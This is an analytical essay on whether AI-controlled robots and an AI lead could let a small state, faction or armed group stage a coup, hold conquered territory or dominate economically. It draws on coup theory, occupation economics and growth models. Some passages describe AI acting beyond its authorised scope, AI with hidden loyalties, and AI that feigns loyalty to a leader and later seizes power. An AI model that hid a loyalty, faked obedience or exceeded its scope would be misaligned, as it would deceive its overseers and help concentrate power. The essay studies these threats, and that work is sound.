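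Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and recent campaigns have relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. If this is right, rulers were already defeating most uprisings with human soldiers and police. But a one-in-three chance of losing power is still a serious danger to a ruler, and machines would reduce it.

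Soldiers are less likely to refuse orders to use force against foreigners than against their own people. Stephan and Chenoweth note that differences of language, religion and culture between a movement and its opponents may reduce the movement's leverage. When Bahrain's monarchy crushed an uprising in 2011, most of the protesters were Shia, while the security forces came largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad. An invading army usually has even less in common with the people it controls. A small state that occupies its neighbour is therefore less likely to face refusals than a government that orders soldiers to shoot their own relatives, so it would gain less by replacing its soldiers with machines.

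### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Forethought identifies three developments that could let a leader stage a coup with few or no human supporters: singular loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access to powerful AI.

Singular loyalty could come about without anybody intending a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country on bad terms with a rival is buying robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, who is already commander-in-chief, asks for robots that obey his orders. The request sounds reasonable, and there is great pressure to deploy the robots quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

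Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey one person by default. There will probably be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the army. But institutional leaders have real authority and good excuses for demanding obedience, and a war or other emergency would reduce scrutiny of them. Something similar could happen in the civil service, where officials now have some freedom to delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist.

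A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed it.

Exclusive access to advanced AI matters even if no robots are in service. A plotter today needs strategists, lawyers and technical experts, and any of them might report him. If he alone had AI better than the best human experts, he could get this help without telling anyone. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to frontier AI as it becomes more expensive and companies withhold their most dangerous models. AI company employees now use the best models because they develop them, but once AI does that work, only a few executives might have access. If many people had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check.

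Each of the three makes the others more dangerous. For example, a leader with exclusive access could get advice on how to win approval for loyal military systems. Someone with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else might also take over autonomous weapons the state had already deployed.

No government has yet lost power in this way, but a leader could remove human checks through a series of decisions that each looked normal at the time.

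The same checks can weaken without anyone plotting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people fairly well partly because they need them, and could stop doing so as AI takes over people's work. They say a country's police, intelligence services and army tie its government to the population in two ways. The government can't do too much harm to the people it recruits these forces from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand by while others did. Individual soldiers and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders, and the threat of revolution underlies both constraints.

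Automation would weaken all of these. A government might buy the machines for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs, less corruption or fear of a rival country. It might treat people well for years afterwards, and they would not discover how little leverage they had until a later government treated them badly.

As a partial precedent, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. These states still use some of the money to keep their elites and armies loyal, so they show that a ruler can depend less on taxpayers, but not that he can do without soldiers.

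### Why part of an army may be enough

A faction would not have to automate the whole army. Suppose an army has 100 battalions, and five of them consist of robots that obey one general. If the other 95 fought together against him, then under Lanchester's square law each robot would have to be 361 times as effective as each opponent to match them. But the rest of the army may never fight, as past coups with only a few battalions show.

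Singh's theory explains why. Most commanders wait to see who is winning, so a general needs to persuade them that he is. With five obedient battalions, he would not have to recruit five battalion commanders, any of whom might betray him. The other commanders would also know that those units would not waver, which would make his victory look more likely. The Soviet plotters of 1991 might have behaved differently if they had been sure of even a few units.

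However, robots might also make the rest of the army more willing to fight. Singh observes that the two sides in a coup usually avoid heavy violence because both want to rule the country and so don't want to ruin it. Soldiers who hesitate to kill their countrymen would have much less reason to hold back against robots. Some might also see a coup carried out by robots as a threat to their jobs. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

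Crowds could become less effective against armed force. During Turkey's failed coup in 2016, the plotters captured a television station and broadcast to the nation, a tactic consistent with Singh's account. President Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Some soldiers fired on civilians that night, but a crowd can at least hope that a tank's crew will refuse to shoot, whereas a robot would hold its fire only if someone had built it to.

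Taking the capital is also much easier than running the country. Five battalions can surround a palace, but the general would then need officials, police and the other 95 battalions to accept his orders. Until machines could do their work too, he would still need a coalition, though he could assemble most of it after taking the capital.

### The people who keep the machines running

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend instead on the engineers who update the software, the technicians who repair the machines, the companies that supply parts and communications, and the few people with the access rights to change the machines' orders or shut them down. Together these people could form a new winning coalition much smaller than the old one.

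In the selectorate model, a smaller coalition can cost more than a larger one. Suppose the same dictator replaces his 1,000 supporters, drawn from a pool of 100,000, with 100 engineers, and only 200 people in the country are qualified. Each engineer must now receive R/S, or $5 million, so the group costs $500 million, half his revenue, compared with $10 million for the old coalition. These numbers are invented, and a real dictator could threaten his engineers as well as pay them. But someone who is hard to replace can demand much more than an ordinary soldier, so a ruler benefits most from automation if many people can maintain the machines.

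Engineers would be worse than soldiers at stopping a massacre or a coup while it was happening. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect immediately, but if software engineers go on strike, the robots will probably keep working until they need an update or a repair. That might take weeks, and a coup can be over in a day. The engineers also may not know what the robots are doing, whereas a soldier can see the people in front of him. The exception is anyone who can switch the robots off immediately, but a ruler would try to keep that power for himself.

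Foreign suppliers could have more leverage than the engineers, because a ruler can't arrest them. When Starlink blocked the Russian military's terminals, one company's decision cut off communications that soldiers relied on. A small state or armed group that buys complete systems might never know whether the seller has kept a way to disable them.

Forethought fears that a ruler could discard even the allies who helped him take power. To do so, he would need machines that could repair one another, produce spare parts and guard their own software. He would also have to trust the machines' reports. One person can't inspect 100,000 robots, so he would have to rely either on human experts, who could deceive him, or on another AI system, which he would also have to check.

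### Would the machines obey?

In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. An AI system that disobeys its owner is unlikely to protect the public by doing so, since it may have misunderstood the task or be pursuing its own goal. Forethought considers the possibility that a leader stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI would later take power from him.

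Robots running the same AI system would also be much more likely than soldiers to all obey or all refuse an order. This matters because splits within an army often save protesters. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, about 50 will refuse, and at least one almost certainly will. If 1,000 robots run identical copies of one AI system that has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 95% chance that none will refuse and a 5% chance that all will. The example exaggerates the contrast, because soldiers copy each other and robots in different places receive different information.

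Developers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders. If this worked, it might protect people better than human conscience does, since soldiers have obeyed terrible orders throughout history. A properly built robot would not fear its commander or wait to see what other robots did. According to Forethought, however, militaries currently design AI systems only to follow instructions, and rely on human operators to ensure the orders are legal.

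A robot would often have trouble telling which orders are lawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the other is breaking the law. The robot may not have enough information to judge, and a leader could use AI to write a convincing justification for an unlawful order. Forethought discusses letting a committee settle such cases, but if every robot followed the committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. If the robots relied on their own reading of the law, someone might find a loophole that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. Forethought's report recommends testing the systems on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, but doesn't claim this would find every failure.

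One of its more speculative proposals is to ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. This could make a coup much harder, but it would not protect people in neighboring countries. If a small state's parliament approved an invasion, a robot trained to follow that state's law would have no grounds under domestic law to refuse, even if the invasion violated international law. Armed groups and dictators who control their own software would have little reason to include a refusal mechanism.

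### Who gains from obedient machines

A faction inside a strong state would gain the most. The state would already have bought and deployed the machines and trained the technicians, so the faction would only need to control enough of the machines at the right moment. Such a faction has no foreign army to defeat, so the main obstacle it faces today is that soldiers may refuse its orders. No army is yet known to have replaced enough of its soldiers with machines for this to work. Most of Ukraine's ground robots have remote operators, who can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. The danger will grow as armies remove such operators, and it will be greatest in the countries that automate fastest.

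An AI company's leaders have the expertise but no army, so they would need either to gain influence over the state's military machines or to build a private force in secret.

For the ruler of a small state, the first benefit of obedient machines would be less fear of a coup. Good Authority reports that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries and half of Asian countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. Rulers who fear their officers often divide the army into rival forces that watch each other, which makes it worse at fighting wars. A ruler with obedient machines could instead build a strong, unified force and use it against a neighbour. But he would probably have to buy the machines from a larger country, and the supplier might be harder to control than his officers.

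An armed group would gain less from obedient machines than a government that conscripts its soldiers. Many of the group's fighters joined because they believe in the cause, so it may have less trouble with refusal. It would also have to acquire the machines first. They could reduce leaks and desertions, but the group would depend on a few technicians whom the government it was fighting could kill or bribe.

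Automation could also deprive outsiders of one of their best ways to win. Clive, the Houthis and HTS all won partly because soldiers on the other side stood aside, defected or went home. If Assad had commanded an army of obedient machines, HTS's leaflets urging defection would have been useless, and HTS would have had to destroy that army to reach Damascus.

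## Whether seized territory and resources pay when labour is automated

A small actor that took and held territory with obedient machines would still have to pay for them. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether conquerors can extract enough from a hostile population to cover the cost of controlling it. Robots could make a garrison cheaper, but they could also reduce the conqueror's revenue by making the inhabitants' work less valuable.

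### What occupiers took from industrial countries

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies if they repress opposition and force people to collaborate. He was arguing against the view that trade and investment now create so much wealth that conquest is bound to lose money. His twentieth-century cases include Germany's occupation of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of nearly all of Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr valley in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe.

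Liberman thinks modern societies are especially vulnerable to coercion. A subsistence farmer can hide his grain and feed his family without help, but a factory worker in a city needs wages, rations and electricity, and an occupier can cut off all three. The occupier can then offer food to people who cooperate and threaten everyone else.

Occupied France fits this argument. From 1940 Germany charged the French government 400 million francs a day for the occupation, or roughly a third of France's prewar output each year. In mid-1942 Germany had only about 3,000 ordinary police in the occupied zone, because some 100,000 French police went on working. However, Germany's huge armies elsewhere in Europe made resistance look hopeless, and a small state or armed group would have no such armies in reserve.

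Conquest was less clearly profitable elsewhere. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and their government paid them to stay away. They held out for about eight months, until the government could no longer afford to pay them. The Soviet Union took machinery and reparations from Eastern Europe after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling the region oil below the world price. An occupier with robots that could run the mines could have broken the Ruhr strike.

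### Why conquest may pay less than it did

Industry has changed since the occupations Liberman studied. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, concluded that four changes in global production had together significantly reduced the benefits of conquering the most advanced economies. Companies have spread production across many countries, so an invader captures only some of the stages. More of the value depends on what workers know, and workers can leave or do their jobs badly. An invader that captured Taiwan's chip factories intact, for example, would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of cooperative engineers.

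If AI could do the engineers' work, the invader would no longer need them, but could then probably build a factory at home. Brooks's argument also gives little reason to expect that a poor country with a lot of oil would be safe, because its oilfields can't be moved out of an invader's reach.

In 2011 Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner proposed an explanation for why rich states stopped taking colonies. In their theory, a new technology sometimes gives a few states a military advantage, and they expand. Changes in military technology then erode the advantage, while rising wages make an empire more expensive to run. Economic development also makes land, minerals and capital less worth seizing, so strong states lose interest in conquest while weak states are unable to carry it out.

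AI could reverse much of this. It might give someone a new military advantage, and robots would reduce the labour cost of an occupation. If machines did most of the work, land, minerals and energy might become more valuable relative to everything else. But the theory predicts that the advantage would fade again, so an empire held by robots could become expensive to defend once its neighbours had robots too. Other explanations for the end of the colonial empires include American pressure and nationalist movements that grew too strong to suppress. If American pressure was the main reason, cheaper garrisons alone would not bring colonies back.

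### What states have seized since 1945

Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after 1945, but Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war.

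Writing in Foreign Affairs, Dan Altman gave Russia's seizure of Crimea as an example and warned that China could do something similar in the South China Sea. Crimea, with about two million people, was unusually large for such a seizure, but the Ukrainian troops there hardly fought. Large conquests have declined overall while small ones have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is an obvious exception.

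Small seizures would suit a small actor with machines, but might not gain it much. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of a territory nor the ethnicity of its people explains most attempts to seize territory since 1945. They think those responsible often want to be seen seizing territory, and trace many attempts to officers hoping to advance their careers. If so, making conquest cheaper might have less effect on how often it happens than profit alone would suggest.

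### A break-even calculation

Suppose a territory has one million people who produce $10 billion a year. An occupier can take a fifth of this, or $2 billion. Holding the territory takes 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 in total, and each soldier costs $100,000 a year. The garrison costs $2 billion a year, so the occupier breaks even.

If robots could do the garrison's work for a tenth of the price, or $10,000 for each soldier replaced, the occupier would gain $1.8 billion a year. Robots might now cost $54,000 for each soldier replaced, and might cost $3,000 after mass production.

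Cheap robots would also make the occupation less vulnerable to resistance. If strikes and sabotage halved the occupier's revenue, it would lose $1 billion a year with soldiers but still gain $800 million with robots. The occupier would also have to recover the cost of the invasion. If the invasion cost $9 billion, that would take five years without serious resistance or outside interference. Iraq kept Kuwait's oilfields for only seven months in 1990–91.

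Robots that could replace a whole garrison could probably do most of the inhabitants' jobs too. The occupier could use such robots anywhere, so it would gain from conquest only what it lacked at home, such as land, minerals, energy and existing equipment. If these were worth $1 billion a year and the territory had a million inhabitants, who would have no wages, feeding them at $1 a day each would cost $365 million a year. The occupier could instead guard only the mines and power plants, with a tenth of the robots, and abandon the inhabitants.

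| Who controls the territory and who works | Revenue ($ million a year) | Cost of control | Cost of food | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers control it, inhabitants work | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots control it, inhabitants work | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Robots control it and do the work | 1,000 | 200 | 365 | 435 |
| Robots guard only the mines and power plants, and do the work | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 |

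While the inhabitants work, each brings the occupier $2,000 a year and costs $200 to control. Once robots do the work, each inhabitant brings in nothing and costs $565 to control and feed. The occupier would then more than double its gain by abandoning the inhabitants, and if they kept attacking the mines, it would have a financial reason to drive them out or kill them.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the inhabitants' work being worth nothing to the occupier. Many economists think people could still find paid work, perhaps at very low wages, even if machines were better at everything, as long as the machines had more valuable things to do. The occupier could also leave the inhabitants enough farmland to feed themselves, but it would then lose the use of that land.

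Whether seizing territory pays depends heavily on which jobs robots can do first. They may be able to run a mine well before they can police a town. The inhabitants' labour would then lose its value while the inhabitants were still expensive to control, and an invader would do better to target uninhabited places. If policing were automated first, conquering a working population could temporarily become more profitable than it has been for a long time.

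### Rulers who don't need people's work

Oil states already depend less on their citizens. When people earn more, a government funded by oil gains much less than one funded by taxes. This may help explain the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than their wealth would suggest. For example, oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest incomes per person in Africa, but much of its population stayed poor.

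Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to create similar incentives on a much larger scale. If companies and governments get their revenue from AI that replaces workers, they will have less financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals and other things that make people productive. As a remedy, Drago and Laine want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful and spreads control of AI widely.

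Their argument is mainly about how people's own governments and employers will treat them. It seems to apply more strongly to an occupier, since the people it conquers can't vote it out, and its supporters may see them as enemies. An occupier would also have little reason to adopt the remedy, because useful people with their own AI would be harder to control.

The evidence for the resource curse is disputed. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a well-run democracy, probably because it already was one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that rising resource revenue did not generally make them more authoritarian. If the curse mostly affects countries with weak institutions, established democracies have less to fear from AI. But strong institutions would do little to protect a conquered population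 once the occupier had removed them or taken them over.

Needing people's labour doesn't always make a ruler treat them well. King Leopold II of Belgium needed the people of the Congo to gather rubber, and his regime killed or starved enormous numbers of them. Qatar, by contrast, pays its citizens generously although foreigners do most of the work, and gives those foreigners far less. A ruler may look after people he doesn't need because he identifies with them or fears them. An occupier with a reliable robot garrison would probably have neither reason to look after the people under its control.

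Automation may also be slower or less complete than Drago and Laine fear. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses one barrier, the tacit knowledge that people learn by doing a job and may never write down. Experienced miners may know which tunnels flood and which pumps fail in winter. An occupier would need them until its machines had learned the same things, and until then the miners could bargain or sabotage the mine.

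### Taking money without taking territory

An actor that only wants money may not need territory. North Korea, a poor country under heavy sanctions, has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send abroad without a bank. Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025) reports an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that North Korean hackers took $2.02 billion that year, 51% more than in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* (2025) notes that another firm, Elliptic, reached a similar figure.

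North Korea's total for 2026 is far higher because of a single theft. On 29 October hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The next day, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* put the country's total for the year at $7.4 billion, or 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks worldwide.

Only about $1 billion of that came from thefts other than the Binance one. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) reported roughly $643 million for the first half of 2026, down from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported another suspected theft in September. Without the Binance theft, North Korea would have stolen about half as much as in 2025, so the jump in the total is poor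 evidence of a steady increase.

According to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026), the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for robbing Binance, but President Trump said publicly, "We don't know if it's North Korea." North Korea has denied responsibility.

The thieves may not be able to use all the money. TRM Labs reports that the issuers of some of the stolen currencies and a council that oversees one of the networks froze nearly $2.7 billion. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* puts the loss after freezes at $3.6 billion and says the original haul equalled nearly 20% of North Korea's estimated annual output. Even $3.6 billion is twice what the occupier in the example would gain in a year from a working population policed by robots.

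The theft may have been carried out by very few people. Experts told the Straits Times that TraderTraitor might have only a dozen or so members, though they belong to a much larger organisation. Mint's *North Korea’s hacker army* cites a 2024 South Korean intelligence estimate of about 8,400 cyberwarfare personnel, and says North Korea selects 150 to 200 students a year for training, starting at around age 11 or 12. Divided among all 8,400, $3.6 billion comes to about $430,000 each, more than four times what each soldier brings in when human soldiers hold the territory in the example.

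It is unclear how much AI contributed to the theft. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that Binance said the hackers had used an internal AI tool. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* says Binance did not identify the tool or explain how it helped (the headline figure appears to be in Australian dollars). An investigator at TRM Labs told the Straits Times that the group's novel techniques suggested it was using AI extensively. According to Mint, an 11-country team monitoring sanctions found in 2025 that TraderTraitor had obtained accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese AI service DeepSeek.

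None of this shows how much the group could have stolen without AI, which may have made the work faster or easier. Small teams of North Korean hackers were already stealing very large sums when AI models were much less capable. The group took $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and Head Topics describes its techniques at Binance as familiar.

North Korea's hackers also have advantages that most small actors could not provide. Their government trains them for years and protects them from arrest abroad, its nuclear weapons make military retaliation dangerous, and it has little legitimate trade left to lose. A small state that depends on trade would risk much more, and an armed group would have to hide its hackers from every government it had robbed. Stolen money could still help an actor that wanted territory. The example's robot garrison costs $200 million a year,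 so $3.6 billion would pay for it for 18 years, if the actor could find someone willing to sell it the robots.

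## Whether a small actor could get and keep a lead in AI

Robots would help a small actor much less if its victims and their protectors had equally good ones. Suppose AI lets each dollar of military spending buy ten times as much fighting strength. An attacker that alone had this AI could match a defender with ten times its budget, but if the defender had it too, the attacker would be as far behind as before. The concentration-of-power argument therefore holds only if the small actor has better AI than its opponents, or uses it better, for long enough to win.

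Even if all sides had equally capable AI, it would still help small, rich states. If a rich state of one million people has the same military budget as a poor state of 50 million, the poor state has the advantage while wars need soldiers, but loses it once machines do the fighting. An armed group or a small, poor state would gain little this way because it is short of money as well as people.

The largest possible asymmetry is a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. Most research on lasting leads in AI is about the United States and China, and its conclusions seem less favorable to the leader the smaller that leader is.

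### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and would still be after a century of equal growth. Davidson thinks AI could change this if it automated both mental and physical work. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend the same way, so its growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate significantly.

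He illustrates the idea with a curve on which a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant, its output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

On this curve, the largest economy increases its lead over the others, and a small one hardly grows. Suppose a country with 25% of world output starts by growing at 5% a year. A country with 0.5% of world output, roughly the share of the United Arab Emirates, is a fiftieth of the size, so it starts by growing at 0.1% a year. After ten years, the large economy has doubled, while the small one has grown by 1%.

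The curve assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If they trade, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Eight times 25% would exceed 100%, so he is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's. By the same calculation, a country with 0.5% of world output would reach only about 4%.

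A country that cut off trade would also lose goods it needs, because no country makes everything itself. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover how to build the chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson thinks a country with most of the world's output could accept a temporary loss, which would put it in a strong position to negotiate. A small state that stopped trading would mostly hurt itself, unless it had a monopoly like ASML's, and even ASML depends on foreign suppliers.

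Davidson is more worried about copying, because competitors can imitate each new technology that the leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing, which alone made similar models much easier to build. Competitors can also train their own AI on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and take robots apart to see how they work.

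The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories, so the new robots end up in Germany. A small state would have even fewer factories at home, so it would depend more on such deals. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

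A small state might join a winning bloc instead of trying to lead alone. But Davidson notes that a bloc that has excluded the rest of the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Small members of a bloc would therefore have good reason to fear being excluded next.

Davidson also considers a race to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to take most of the solar system's energy could make that lead permanent. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a small state would get very little. It would do well only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

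### How long a small economy would take

Suppose an actor has a share s of world output, and its output grows faster than the rest of the world's by d a year, measured as a continuous rate. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at s/(1 − s) and is e^(dt) times as large after t years. The actor has caught up when the ratio reaches 1, which takes:

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / d

| Starting share of world output | Years at d = 0.2 | Years at d = 0.5 | Years at d = 1 |
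|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 19.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5% | 26.5 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.1% | 34.5 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

Growth compounds, so a small actor's disadvantage is less than its size suggests. An economy that starts with a fiftieth of another's share takes less than five times as long. But it has to keep its technology to itself throughout. If the lead lasts only five years at d = 0.2, a country that starts with 25% of world output ends up with about 48%, and one that starts with 0.5% ends up with 1.3%.

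Overtaking a single neighbour is much easier. A state with 0.5% of world output would catch up with a neighbour that has 2% in about seven years at d = 0.2, provided the neighbour couldn't get the same AI from an ally.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when an early lead in AI grows and when it disappears. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening because the leader's gains reinforce each other, and that the follower can't realistically close. The model has a leader and a follower, and it assumes that AI can do all human work, that it is reliable and that nobody loses control of it.

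Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. Both are logarithms, so zero means that the two sides are equal. When computing hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, a simplified form of the model is:

dx/dt = −c₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx − c₂z

Here c₁ and c₂ measure how quickly the follower catches up in quality and in use. The constant β measures how much an AI system improves because people use it, for instance by producing data to learn from, and ρ measures how much improvements in the system increase its use. If c₁ and c₂ are both positive, the lead grows when βρ is greater than c₁c₂. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both 0.2, so that the gap in quality or in use would halve in about three and a half years if the other gap had no effect on it. Then c₁c₂ is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is 0.01,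 and grows if they are both 0.3, since βρ is 0.09.

A lead can also grow in two other ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, so a lead in quality grows by itself. In the model, this makes c₁ negative, and the gap then always widens. The second starts with a shortage of hardware. The leader spends its extra income on datacentres, which let it use more AI. That use improves the AI and brings in more income.

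Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth, the two sides converged. Reaching a 100-fold gap in 20 years is equivalent to d = 0.23, close to the lowest rate in the table above.

The 100-fold gaps resulted mostly from an intelligence explosion, which occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a gap that large. Whether an explosion occurs depends on values that Sytsma drew evenly from a range, and five-eighths of that range produces one. That implies a 100-fold gap in nearly 80% of the simulations with an explosion and only about 5% of those without. The finding that one in two simulations reached a 100-fold gap therefore depends heavily on the range he chose, and he warns against treating the results as forecasts.

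He also simulated followers who react once the leader has five times their income per person. The strongest reaction slowed both the leader's research and its construction of hardware. Among simulations that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, this reaction prevented the gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one. Followers would usually have time to react, though. In a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without.

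The model tracks income per person, so it leaves out the size of the leader's population. A state with a thousandth of the world's population and 100 times everyone else's income per person would produce about 9% of world output. It could probably defeat most of its neighbours, but the rest of the world would still have ten times its resources.

### Chips, factories and robots

A country needs chips, electricity, datacentres, factories and skilled people to turn a lead in AI software into military strength. Until AI can do AI research without help, the country also needs AI researchers, who are scarce and easier for a rich state to hire than for an armed group.

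Sytsma cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of about $410 billion a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI would approach $1 trillion a year by 2027. A state with 0.5% of world output produces about $500 billion a year. Spending 10% of that on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma treats as a wartime level of effort, would come to $50 billion. The United States could match this with 0.2% of its output. Building capacity also takes time, 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a datacentre.

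Factories are even more concentrated. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026) ("China leads industrial robot installation with 354,000 new units") gives figures for the other large markets. Both articles draw on the annual report of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* compares the number of robots with the number of workers.

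| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 452 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |

Small states can automate thoroughly. Singapore has 873 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to IFR (2026), second only to South Korea and more than four times China's figure. But Singapore has only around 450,000 manufacturing workers, which implies about 39,000 robots, as many as China installs in six weeks.

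Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, so these figures are a guide to manufacturing capacity rather than military strength. The market for humanoid robots is still small. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Chinese firms had close to 90% of it in 2025. Two of them sold more than 5,000 robots each, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. China also makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and has tightened its controls on rare earth exports. A small actor that wanted to build its own drones or robots in large numbers would probably need China's permission or a way to smuggle in parts.

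### How quickly others catch up

A lead in AI software is hard to keep because software spreads much faster than factories do. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify these open models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be larger in practice than scores on standard tests indicate.

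Governments can also steal advances that companies don't publish. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy called "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. In the meantime, it would use smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one or two years behind the United States in AI instead of four or five. If a superpower can't keep its discoveries from its main rival, a small state with a weaker intelligence service would have even more trouble protecting its own.

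An actor can also buy access to AI over the internet, as most companies do. The seller can monitor how the AI is used and cut off access, so this is a poor basis for a secret invasion.

When AI spreads quickly, a small actor can get good AI more easily but will find it harder to get better AI than its enemies have. When a company publishes an open model, an armed group can download it the same day as the government it is fighting.

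### Would a lead of a few months be enough?

A four-month lag might be dangerous if technology were advancing much faster than today. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years. If it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

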